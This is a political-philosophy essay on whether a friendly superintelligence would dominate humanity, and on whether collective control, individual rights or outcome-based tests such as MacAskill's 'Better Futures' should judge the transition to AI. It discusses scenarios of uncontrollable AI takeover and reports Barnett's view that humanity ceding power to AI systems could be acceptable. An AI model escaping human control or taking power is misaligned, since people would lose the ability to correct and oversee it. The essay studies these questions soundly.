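Republican philosophers, most prominently Philip Pettit, have a precise account of domination. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the party that interferes to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax is not arbitrary in this sense if the people who pay it can challenge it effectively.

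Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to AI. He takes his starting point from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, who said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow argues that success would not be enough, since the pet of a kind owner is still a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, reconstructs Sparrow's reasoning in numbered premises, which come to this:

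1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if something dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never does so.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Anyone who thinks of freedom as Berlin's negative liberty will reject the third premise, because on that view people are free as long as nobody actually interferes with them. Sparrow suspects that negative liberty is popular among writers on friendly AI partly because powerful technology companies and their founders fund much of the work. Even if he is right about their motives, their view of freedom could still be correct. His better reason for the premise is that dependence changes how people live. An employee whose boss can fire her on a whim learns to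 guess what he wants and avoid annoying him, even if he has never fired anyone. People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" when they can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, but humans would have good reason to flatter a superintelligence.

The third premise can seem to imply that everyone is already unfree. Barnett observed that a person could do little if everyone else decided to kill her. A republican can answer that the law would punish those who tried, and that the person they threatened shares control of the law. Nothing comparable would restrain an AI stronger than every court and army.

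Sparrow defends the fourth premise against three replies. One is that a friendly AI would interfere only for people's benefit. He answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because people's freedom would vanish as soon as the dictator changed its mind.

Another is that the AI could ask people what they want and carry out their wishes, as a civil service does for an elected government. Sparrow argues that this is not enough, because power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", meaning that those who hold it must justify what they do and citizens can stop them if the justification fails. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but the literature on superintelligence generally assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any such attempt.

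The last reply is that designers might guarantee that the AI never wants to harm anyone. Sparrow distinguishes between an AI that never will act against people's interests and one that *cannot*. If an AI would succeed if it tried to enslave people, they are at its mercy even if it never tries. To remove the domination, designers would have to make it impossible for the AI to want to try. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build such limits into a superintelligence and wonders whether a system with them would be a genuine agent. Permanently fixing its motives could also lock in a mistaken idea of people's interests.

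The fourth premise therefore depends on a prediction about technology. If people could reliably switch off a superintelligence, or if several systems could check each other in ways that people controlled, its power would not be arbitrary. Sparrow calls the assumption that a superintelligence would escape such limits "an article of faith" in the literature, and he says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is coming. His argument is strongest against building an AI that nobody can control. He concludes that if there really is a risk of superintelligence, people should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. This conclusion is broader than his argument requires, since much AI research is about systems that people can switch off.

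### Luck's comparison with God

Luck asks whether the same premises would show that people should hope God doesn't exist. He considers God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne describes him, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being who is therefore perfectly good. Such a God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove him from power or look him in the eye as an equal. Each of Sparrow's reasons for thinking a friendly AI would dominate people seems to apply to God at least as well. Anyone who hopes God exists must therefore reject one of the premises.

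Luck rejects the first, at least as it stands. He thinks people should want as much freedom as they can have while someone is still able to stop them when that is right. To support this, he imagines a future in which a friendly AI gives humanity endless luxury. People grow decadent and fearful and decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten them. In one version, the AI can't act against their wishes, and they wipe out or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates humanity.

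Luck finds a more familiar example in the family. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents have to hold some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would damage the care and intimacy that children need. She still thinks parents should dominate their children as little as possible. Luck uses the example to argue that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children. In his view, what matters is whether the dominating party interferes only when it should. For instance, it should tolerate a parent who scolds a child slightly too harshly, but stop one who burns a child with a cigarette.

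Some people would accept the conclusion about God. The writer Christopher Hitchens compared life under an all-seeing God to life in North Korea and said he was glad there was no evidence for such a God. But even those who hope for God have a reason to treat an AI differently. In Swinburne's account, God is good by nature, whereas people would have to judge an AI's goodness from its behaviour and design. They might discover a mistake only after losing the power to correct it. Luck says he is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent.

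His example of the aliens also supports less power than a custodian has, because it shows only that it can be good for someone to prevent an atrocity against others. A police officer who rescues a child from abuse doesn't gain the right to decide where the family lives, and she answers to a court for what she did. An AI could likewise have the power to stop a massacre but not to decide how large the human population should be or which technologies people may invent.

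Luck doesn't dispute that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people. He and Sparrow disagree about how much that would matter, which probably depends on what the AI prevents and how sure people can be of its judgement.

### Whether collective control would cure the domination

A custodian could dominate people by having the power to interfere in two kinds of choice. It could stop a woman from marrying the person she loves, which is her own choice, or overturn a treaty about Mars, which people can only choose together. Sparrow speaks of "humanity" and of "us" without separating the two kinds of domination, but each can occur without the other. An AI that could veto treaties but could not affect anyone's private life would dominate humanity without dominating people in their personal choices. If everyone depended on an AI that could freeze their bank account or change their medicine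 without appeal, it would dominate each of them, even if parliaments could still regulate it and had merely failed to do so.

An AI that acts as a full custodian could override both individual choices and collective decisions. Renzo's account of colonialism suggests how the two wrongs are related. He thinks a colonial power wrongs both the community and its members, and that the wrong to the community consists of the wrongs to its members. Altman and Wellman would disagree, because they think a group's right to self-determination can't be reduced to individual rights. On either view, the same woman could object both that the AI can forbid her marriage and that it can overturn her community's treaty.

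Collective control would stop the AI from dominating humanity, because people could change its instructions or switch it off. But this would not by itself protect individuals. Suppose that a town council controls an AI that assigns housing, and a majority votes to have it move an unpopular family to a flood plain. The AI does only what the townspeople tell it to, but the family is now at the mercy of its neighbours. The family also needs rights that it can enforce against the majority, such as an appeal to an independent court. Pettit's theory requires something of this sort, because people in every part of society must be able to challenge the decisions that affect them.

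Individual rights, in turn, are insecure without collective control. If the AI custodian ran the appeal court itself, the family could win every case and still depend on the AI's willingness to obey its own rulings. A court protects people from the most powerful party only if someone else can enforce its judgements, and enforcing them against a superintelligence would take many people acting together. On the republican view, then, each goal needs the other for a practical reason, since people need joint control to restrain the AI and individual rights to protect them from one another.

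It also matters who shares control of the AI. If all of humanity controlled it by majority vote, the 3.5 million people of Uruguay would each have a vote, like the Libyans in Stilz's example, but the rest of the world could still use the AI to overrule them on how to run their own country.

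## The view that neither goal is the right test

Some people think we should judge the transition to advanced AI by how good the resulting future is for everyone in it, including animals and perhaps the AI systems themselves. Even if people in every country shared control of AI and had secure rights against one another, they could still use it to do terrible things. They could start a war that killed everyone, neglect those who have no vote, or settle for a much worse future than they could have had. Voters in today's democracies could ban factory farming, but they mostly haven't, and factory farms slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year (MacAskill, *Better Futures*, 2025).

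### Surviving and flourishing

*Better Futures* is a series of essays from Forethought, and MacAskill wrote two of the main ones with his colleague Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill distinguishes surviving from flourishing. Humanity survives, by his definition, if it avoids extinction and any other near-total loss of value this century, such as permanent disempowerment by AI systems whose own future would be worth nothing. Flourishing is how good the future will be if humanity survives, as a percentage of the best future it could feasibly reach. A future counts as 10% if it is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of that best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

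Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future. The expected value is then 8% of that best future. Removing all the risk would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. If they are right, survival and human control could secure only a small part of the value at stake.

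MacAskill announced the series in a post, *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where a reader who works full-time on aligning AI objected that no detailed look at the problem supports a risk of disaster below 10%. The argument holds even if the risk is much higher. If the chance of survival were only 20%, the gain from perfect flourishing would still be more than twice the gain from certain survival, and the gains would be equal at 10%. The estimate of flourishing therefore matters at least as much as the estimate of survival, and it is much harder to check. MacAskill once put it below 1% and now puts it at 5–10%.

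### Avoiding catastrophe and achieving a good future

Whether individual autonomy and collective self-determination are enough depends on the outcome they are meant to secure. Avoiding catastrophe mainly requires people to act on a wish that nearly all of them share. MacAskill estimates that Americans would collectively pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a disaster that would kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points. People who kept control of AI would have a strong reason to use it to prevent extinction, although companies racing each other might still take risks that none of them would take without competitors.

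A good future requires more than individual autonomy and collective self-determination. People would also have to care about beings who cannot vote or protest, and be right about what is good for them. MacAskill sees little desire today to prevent a subtle moral mistake that would affect people thousands of years from now.

His standard is also far above what most people mean by a good future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against seeing a future that achieves a tiny fraction of the best as barren, since its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far. Someone content with such a future can accept much of the argument and still think a free and self-governing humanity has a fair chance of reaching it.

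### Why a near-best future is a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. Many people would say such a world is nearly as good as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a world with this much freedom and abundance could still have a flaw that took away most of its value, even if nobody living there noticed.

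Many questions raised by advanced AI have no answer that is safe on every reasonable moral view. One is how to treat digital beings, meaning minds that run on computers. If people owned them as they own software today, most of the minds in existence might live much worse lives than they could have. If digital beings had full voting rights instead, they might soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster on any moral view that gives human values special importance. Another is how to settle space. If whoever arrives first may keep what they find, a few people could own most of the galaxy. Equal shares might go to people who waste them, and some environmentalists would want nobody to settle there at all.

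If the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum, one bad answer could ruin the result. Suppose a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is about 0.02. If five factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the expected product is about 0.03, and half the time the product is below 0.01.

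Scale matters too. If two equally happy planets are twice as good as one, then even a perfect civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. We could avoid this by capping how good a future can be, with the cap low enough that a common-sense utopia around a single star reaches at least half of it. But suppose we cap bad things in the same way and count them separately. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would then lose at least half its value if one part in 10²² went badly. If we instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the cap, small flaws matter less, but a tiny shift in the balance could turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

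These calculations are only as convincing as the moral views behind them. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's account, we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this is unintuitive, and add that even if we should hope for a gamble, it may not be right to take it. A reader who finds the comparison absurd could reasonably conclude that the measure is flawed.

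A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but engineers build aeroplanes because they aim to. Humanity might likewise aim at a near-best future if most people came to agree on what is good and wanted to bring it about, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that they would. People now agree that health and wealth are good partly because these help with almost any goal, so the agreement could break down once everyone had plenty of both. Past moral progress also depended heavily on wronged groups speaking up for themselves, which chickens can't do. MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people with different values.

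### Replies to the argument

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critique of the whole series, points out that the model of multiplied factors leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Humanity could spread suffering wildlife to other planets or punish wrongdoers cruelly for centuries, and making such a humanity more powerful would do harm. Moorhouse answers that he and MacAskill left such futures out to keep the argument focused, not because they think them unimportant. The omission also affects the case for human control, because a humanity that steers badly could do harm as well as achieve too little.

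According to the same post, people probably cannot predict how today's actions will affect the distant future. A space treaty signed now could be a mistake if a later superintelligence would have helped people write a better one. MacAskill agrees that this is the weakest part of his case, and says it is unclear how much anyone can do to improve flourishing.

Another reader compared society to a ship already at sea. If the crew will probably never find the perfect island, they might do better to keep moving into slightly better waters. Moorhouse replied that asking which actions make a great future more likely is only a rule of thumb, and that he hopes it leads to similar policies as aiming for steady improvement. The two approaches could conflict, though, because the nearest improvement may lead away from the best future.

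### AI systems as moral patients

Matthew Barnett, who argued that law could keep humans safe among stronger AI systems, also made an impartial argument that humanity's decline need not be a loss. It is hard to see why it should matter in itself whether a mind runs on cells or silicon. If AI systems can feel, or perhaps if they only want things, they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake, and their success matters as well as ours. Most people think it good that children grow up and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully, and Barnett would extend the same attitude to AI systems. A flourishing AI civilisation might then be worth having even if humans held a much smaller share of power in it.

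In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill notes that the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so digital beings in the solar system alone could outnumber wild animals by more than a billion to one. If the digital beings had good lives, their lives might make up nearly all the value in the future.

Impartiality can support much more extreme conclusions than Barnett's. A reader recalled a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen imagined aliens who might destroy humanity but be happier on Earth than people are. Cowen said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on their side, and the philosopher Peter Singer replied, "you've just met one". Another reader found this chilling, but the first reader defended Singer. Barnett defends only a peaceful and lawful decline, but someone who judges the transition purely by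 its outcome needs a further reason to require that it be peaceful and lawful.

Barnett's argument also depends on facts about AI that nobody has established. He compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost power while most other people gained. Those people could clearly enjoy and suffer things, but nobody yet knows whether AI systems can. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety reported in 2025 that larger models have more coherent preferences, but a system might choose consistently without feeling anything. If feeling is what matters and AI systems have none, humans would be giving most of the world's resources to machines for which nothing can go well or badly.

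Even if digital minds had feelings, their lives might not be good. Companies would probably create them in order to use them, and could design them never to complain. A conscious AI might also have goals that lead it to mistreat others, and today's developers don't fully know what goals their models have.

The uncertainty is also a reason not to assume that AI systems don't matter. If they can suffer, humans could commit one of the worst wrongs in history by keeping all the power and treating them as software. But even if AI systems are moral patients, they shouldn't necessarily make the major decisions. A five-year-old can't vote, even though her interests count as much as anyone's. Humans could give weight to AI systems' interests while keeping control over those decisions, although they might not judge those interests fairly.

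### Growiec on a good future under superintelligence

In January 2026 the economist Jakub Growiec considered what a good future would look like if a superintelligence controlled the world. He judges that future by how well the AI pursues humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2004 to mean roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, so far as those wishes agree. Suppose most people want cheap chicken but would give it up if they fully understood how the birds live. An AI pursuing humanity's extrapolated volition would close the farms, whereas one that only followed the latest vote might keep them open.

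Growiec doubts that anyone can write this goal down, because people learn what they want as technology gives them new possibilities. He regards religions and philosophies, including utilitarianism, as simplified models of it at best. The AI would therefore have to keep improving its understanding of the goal, and never use its power for its own ends. He says nobody knows how to build such an AI, and that he can't imagine a concrete path to this future.

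People's considered wishes may also have little in common. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare moral reflection to a walk in which two people set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Growiec himself leaves open whether the wishes of animals or AI systems should count, and even whether humanity's considered wishes would include the good of people whose work the economy no longer needs.

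Human control still matters in Growiec's account because people want it. He thinks that people generally try to control as much of their surroundings as they can, and concludes that humanity would never willingly give up control of its own future. Even a bloodless takeover by a kind AI might then be a dystopia, though he calls this an intuition that he can't prove. His argument for it is weak because he also describes control as a means to almost any goal, and people don't need the means if they are given the goal. If they want control mainly to be safe and healthy, an AI that kept them safe and healthy might give them what they wanted.

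### The defenders' answer

Defenders of human agency can accept that what ultimately matters is how good the future is, but deny that anyone can use this as a test during the transition. People disagree about which moral view is right, so they can't check whether a proposed future is close to the best possible one. They can more easily check whether they could still change that future later.

MacAskill recommends something similar. He thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so he proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards them. In a viatopia the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish, many futures are still possible, and people make major decisions thoughtfully. The long reflection Ord favours is one version. MacAskill judges the transition by its outcome, but his advice for now is close to collective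 self-determination, with the added condition that people reflect well.

But uncertainty doesn't always favour caution. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a cautious plan, which gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction, with a risky one, which gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. Either plan can be better, depending on how we compare the stakes across different moral views. Defenders of agency can answer that people who chose the cautious plan could try for something better later if they kept the power to revise it, whereas nobody could recover from extinction.

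MacAskill has also raised a consideration in favour of a single decision-maker. Suppose a near-best future requires humanity to get five questions right, with an even chance on each. If different people decide each question independently, the chance that all five are right is 1 in 32. If one ruler decides all five, the answers may all depend on whether that ruler is wise, and the chance could be as high as 1 in 2. MacAskill says he feels torn about this but still leans strongly towards liberal, decentralised societies.

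People are more likely to get all five questions right if they can revise their answers. If they could recognise each mistake and had up to five attempts at every question, their chance would be about 85%. A ruler could try again too, but only if he admitted that he had been wrong. But revision protects only against mistakes that people notice and want to correct, and they might never notice that they had wronged a digital worker designed to enjoy its servitude.

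The other answer is that choosing one's own life may be part of what makes it good. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in a state of bliss without meaningful autonomy or growth. These beings lack nothing if only conscious experience matters, but if a good life also requires things such as knowledge, friendship and autonomy, the future has lost almost everything of value. And if a future's value is the product of several factors, one of which is autonomy, no amount of happiness can make up for its absence.

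This supports individual autonomy more directly than it supports steering, since people under a custodian could still choose their own work, friends and beliefs. To defend steering in the same way, we would have to show that a great future must also come about through a just or legitimate process. MacAskill explicitly leaves open whether it must.

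## Whether humanity can be a self that determines its future

Humanity can determine its future only if it can make decisions. A person has a mind to decide with, and a country has a parliament or a ruler, but humanity has no parliament, agreed aims or common will. More than a billion people were born on a Tuesday, and it would make little sense to say that they should decide something together, because they have no way to do it. People who want humanity to decide its own future need to explain how humanity differs from that group.

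### What control requires

Writers who warn about losing control to AI rarely explain what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it would happen anyway, and a lottery winner didn't control the draw, because the win was luck. Commanding other things is not enough for control either, since a farmer who can't cook will go hungry even after a great harvest.

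Chin and colleagues argue that anyone in control, whether a person or a group, must meet four conditions. A delivery company can illustrate them:

- **Setting and resetting goals.** The company promises next-day delivery, and can drop the promise if fuel prices double.
- **A working control loop.** It senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes, again and again. For example, it tracks its trucks, notices a traffic jam and sends the drivers another way.
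- **Requisite variety.** This term from cybernetics means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. If snow blocks half the roads and the company has no other way to deliver, good planning won't help.
- **Goal alignment.** The goals of the parts must fit the goals of the whole. Drivers paid by the stop might leave parcels at the wrong door to save time.

Individuals can meet these conditions, and so can coordinated groups, from small firms to states. Chin and colleagues think humanity differs from such groups in kind as well as in size, because it has no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge as billions of people argue, trade and imitate each other.

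AI could therefore change humanity's goals without seizing power. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, switching on the algorithmic feed made people's political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they switched it off. AI could also make humanity less resilient. Institutions have usually failed for different reasons, but by late 2025 three companies supplied an estimated 88% of the language models that businesses accessed through the cloud, so many institutions may start to make the same mistakes.

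If goals can emerge without anyone setting them, humanity could seem to be in control of an outcome that most people disliked. Chin and colleagues say that the field of mathematics has the goal of discovering mathematical truths, although nobody ever set it, because an observer can infer it from what mathematicians do. An observer of the drift case could likewise infer that humanity wanted to automate its governments, since everyone was working on it. The first condition is a better test because it also requires that people be able to change the goal, and in the drift case they can't.

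### Whether people can lose control they never had

Some writers object that humanity never had control and so can't lose it. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution or voted on whether the world should have smartphones.

Chin and colleagues answer that control comes in degrees and depends on who is meant to have it and over what. A person who misses a train or a government that loses an election hasn't lost control of everything. Humanity may have had some control over infectious disease and almost none over the spread of smartphones, and it could lose the control it has.

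People can also lose the chance to gain something. A 17-year-old loses something if her country abolishes elections a month before she would have become eligible to vote. Permanent institutions for making decisions worldwide are only about a century old, since the League of Nations began work in 1920. If an AI custodian took over now, humanity would lose its chance to develop them.

The objection is still useful, because if humanity would never have learned to direct its own future, people in the drift case have lost less than they may think.

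### The discursive dilemma

Even if humanity had a parliament, its members' opinions might not combine into a coherent decision. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this problem the discursive dilemma. Suppose three delegates must decide whether to let an AI system run the world's vaccine supply. They agree that they should deploy it if and only if it is safe and the world needs it now.

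| | The system is safe | It is needed now | Deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delegate B | Yes | No | No |
| Delegate C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each delegate is consistent, but together they accept both reasons for deploying the system and refuse to deploy it.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that other procedures share majority voting's problem. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it must accept any combination of consistent opinions, count all voters equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

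A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. If the delegates voted on the two reasons and accepted whatever follows, they would deploy the system although two of the three oppose deployment. They could vote only on deployment and reject it, but then they would have no shared reason to give people waiting for vaccines. If they let a chairman decide everything, the group's judgement would just be his. If they required unanimity, they would reach no view on any of the three questions.

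Whoever chooses the procedure can therefore decide the result. Voters can also manipulate the result. If the delegates vote only on the reasons, for example, B can prevent deployment by pretending to think the system is unsafe. An AI instructed to do what humanity wants could similarly choose the result, because it could cite a majority whether or not it deployed the system.

For a group that votes to be a consistent agent, its members must also keep track of what they have already decided, notice when a new decision conflicts with an earlier one, and have an accepted way to revise one or the other. If the delegates had voted on safety in January and on need in March, someone would have to point out in June that refusing to deploy the system contradicted both votes. National governments have finance ministries partly for this reason, since voters may want lower taxes, higher spending and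 a balanced budget at once.

The dilemma can arise among three people or in any national parliament, yet many firms and states still act fairly consistently, so it doesn't show that humanity can't be an agent. But even a perfect opinion poll of all eight billion people might not reveal a single will. People would first need institutions for forming one.

### Humanity as one agent

Sceptics about global democracy often say that it would need a global demos, meaning a people capable of ruling itself, and that there isn't one. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) reply that this debate has focused too much on who belongs to a demos and too little on what a demos must be able to do. On their account, a collection of people is a demos if they can organise themselves democratically to act as a state does. Whether humanity could become one is then largely a practical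 question, and they suggest that discussion across borders could help. In *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, Valentini considers four versions of the sceptics' argument and finds that none succeeds.

In *The Universal Republic*, Koenig-Archibugi (2024) argues that a democratic world state is possible and desirable. Its citizens would elect its leading officials, and it would make and enforce binding rules and raise taxes, though it could share these powers with national governments. During the French Revolution, the Prussian-born politician Anacharsis Cloots had already called for a republic of all the individuals of the world. Robespierre accused him of preferring to be a citizen of the world rather than of France, and Cloots died on the guillotine. Immanuel Kant thought that reason required a world republic, but he settled for a voluntary league of states, arguably in part because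 he feared that a world state would become a despotism.

Supporters of global democracy often appeal to the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a right to help make it. The florist in Montevideo could use this principle to claim a vote on what American AI companies build.

Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, doubts that the all-affected principle can support such claims. She borrows an example from Nozick, in which four men propose to the same woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. Groups can also have the right to decide alone. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016 without giving them a vote on its admissions policy, and the Navajo Nation may choose the language of its schools even if textbook sellers lose money. We therefore need to know whether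 a person or group already has the right to make a decision alone before we can know who should vote on it.

A supporter of the principle could reply that building a superintelligence isn't like choosing a husband, because nobody has a right to put everyone else's life at risk. Stilz agrees that justice limits what people may do to outsiders, but she doubts that a shared vote is always a good way to enforce those limits. If factories in Peru polluted Bolivia and the two countries voted together on whether to stop the pollution, 30 million Peruvians could outvote 10 million Bolivians.

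She also denies that a global vote would make anyone self-determining. One voter among billions controls nothing, and people who lose the vote must live under decisions they reject. Friends at a restaurant don't become more autonomous by voting on what each of them will eat. As in her account of colonial rule, a shared commitment to a common enterprise makes people self-determining. Most people have no such commitment to a world state, and forcing one on them could leave them less self-determining than they are now.

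Stilz thinks a people can be self-determining under a monarch if its members freely share the commitments on which the monarch acts and have some way to revoke the monarch's authority, such as amending the constitution. By the same reasoning, a people could determine its future through an AI that, unlike the custodian, it had freely authorised and could dismiss.

### Many self-governing peoples

Smaller groups might be selves even if humanity isn't. Altman and Wellman regard self-determination as an irreducibly collective right, and they argue that it belongs to states that adequately protect their own people's human rights and respect everyone else's.

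In *The Paradox of Group Autonomy*, Wellman (2003) asks how a group can have a claim to autonomy if only individual people ultimately matter. He and Altman later answered, roughly, that governing well together is an achievement, and that outsiders who take over fail to respect the people who achieved it.

Humanity has not yet achieved this, because no common institution effectively protects everyone's rights. If we extend the theory to AI, Uruguay would have a complaint against an AI custodian that overrode its laws, but humanity might have none against one that settled Mars, which nobody governs. Someone who thinks humanity would be wronged by the settlement of Mars needs a different account of what makes a group a self.

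In *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, the political theorist David Miller also asks who the self is. Kant held that people who can't avoid living side by side must live under a common state. Miller points out that this principle would settle who belonged in the same state if everyone lived on small islands separated by wide seas. On continents, people deal with neighbours in every direction, so the principle doesn't show where one state should end and the next begin, or why there should be more than one. AI makes the world even less like a set of islands, because a model built in California can affect someone in Montevideo within seconds.

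Miller argues that a democratic people needs cultural as well as political unity. Members of a nation are more likely to trust each other enough to accept losing a vote, and they can see their government's actions as partly their own. By this standard, humanity isn't a self and probably won't become one soon.

Miller admits that it can be hard to say which groups are nations. The Kurds may be one nation or an ethnic minority in four nations, and recent immigrants may not identify with the nation they live in. In *A Nationalist Theory of Secession*, Maguire (2022) argues that nations have a special claim to secede, and contrasts this view with theories like Altman and Wellman's, which allow that other territorial groups can have that claim too.

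Stilz thinks a people comes into being only when its members cooperate through political institutions and come to value doing so. If she is right, humanity isn't a people now but could become one by working together for long enough. But she expects self-determination to divide states more often than it merges them.

Like Nozick's communities, self-governing peoples can't deal separately with decisions that affect all of them. Stilz thinks peoples may have to join global institutions where their cooperation is essential for basic justice, as with climate change. Preventing AI disasters would seem to qualify too. Peoples would still decide most things separately.

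### Decisions that people can challenge

Global governance may not need a collective self. *Democratizing global ‘bodies politic’* argues that democratic legitimacy doesn't come only from a people making decisions. For the pollution in Bolivia, Stilz suggests an international commission that would hear from representatives of those affected and let them appeal its rulings, without giving them a vote.

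A similar body could hear a complaint from Uruguay about an American AI model, suspend the model, and review its own decision two years later. To prevent a custodian or a ruler from having the final say, its judges would only have to make sure that every decision about AI could be challenged, which they could do without knowing what humanity wants.

Such a body would help less in the drift case. If ten thousand firms each lawfully replace their staff with AI systems, there may be no single decision to appeal against. Some decisions, such as launching self-replicating spacecraft, cannot be reversed, so the body would need the power to stop them in advance and someone to enforce its orders. It would then have a large part in steering civilisation, and people would reasonably want a say in who sat on it.

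### The Montreal Protocol

Humanity has already changed course together at least once. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they decided to phase them out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996 for richer countries. Every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

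Chin and colleagues see this as a working control loop for humanity, because people sensed the damage, decided on a ban and carried it out. The loop kept working after the ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

The Protocol is a good counterexample to the claim that humanity has never controlled anything, and it didn't require a world state or a global electorate. Governments made the decisions, including the Soviet government, which its people could not vote out. The Protocol therefore shows that worldwide steering is possible, but not that everyone affected had a fair share in it.

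The governments did give up some of their independence. If they can't reach a consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on a gas the treaty already covers. The new limits bind even the countries that voted against them. In this narrow field, the governments come close to the single agent that List and Koenig-Archibugi describe. They also kept their decisions open to revision, since expert panels review the evidence at least every four years and a country can leave after a year's notice.

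AI would be harder to control in this way. A fairly small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes soon became available, and no army needed CFCs to keep up with its rivals. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. Chin and colleagues mention the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as another sign that humanity can set goals, but global carbon dioxide emissions kept rising after governments adopted it in 1997. Humanity may be able to act as one agent on some problems but not others.

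### AI-assisted deliberation

AI might also help people form a common will. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and others in the United States helped rewrite the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The new rules weighed ten factors and were widely praised, but the process took 20 years.

Tessler and colleagues connect this problem to a trilemma described by the political scientist James Fishkin. A democracy should treat people equally, include as many as possible and let them think issues through together, but it is hard to do all three. Elections include everyone equally but involve little discussion. A citizens' assembly can discuss an issue carefully, but only with a few members. Online forums can include many people and allow discussion, but organised groups may dominate them.

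In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with an AI mediator that they called the Habermas Machine. It involved 5,734 participants, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure, which took about 15 minutes for each question, had five steps:

1. The members of a small group each wrote a short statement of their opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule combined the predictions to select the best candidates.
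3. The members ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner.
4. The AI used the criticisms to write new versions, and the members ranked those.
5. The members chose between the first winner and the revised one.

More than 56% of participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The lead is modest, and the AI's speed may matter more, since it took seconds and people took minutes. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements gave minority opinions weight in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them somewhat more. Results were similar in a representative sample of the British population.

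The procedure can also avoid the discursive dilemma, because people choose between whole statements instead of voting on each claim separately. An AI mediator might suggest a six-month trial of the vaccine system in two countries, which none of the three delegates had proposed. But someone still has to choose the voting rule, and Tessler and colleagues point out that changing it could give minorities more influence. A government running the system could quietly choose the rule that suited it.

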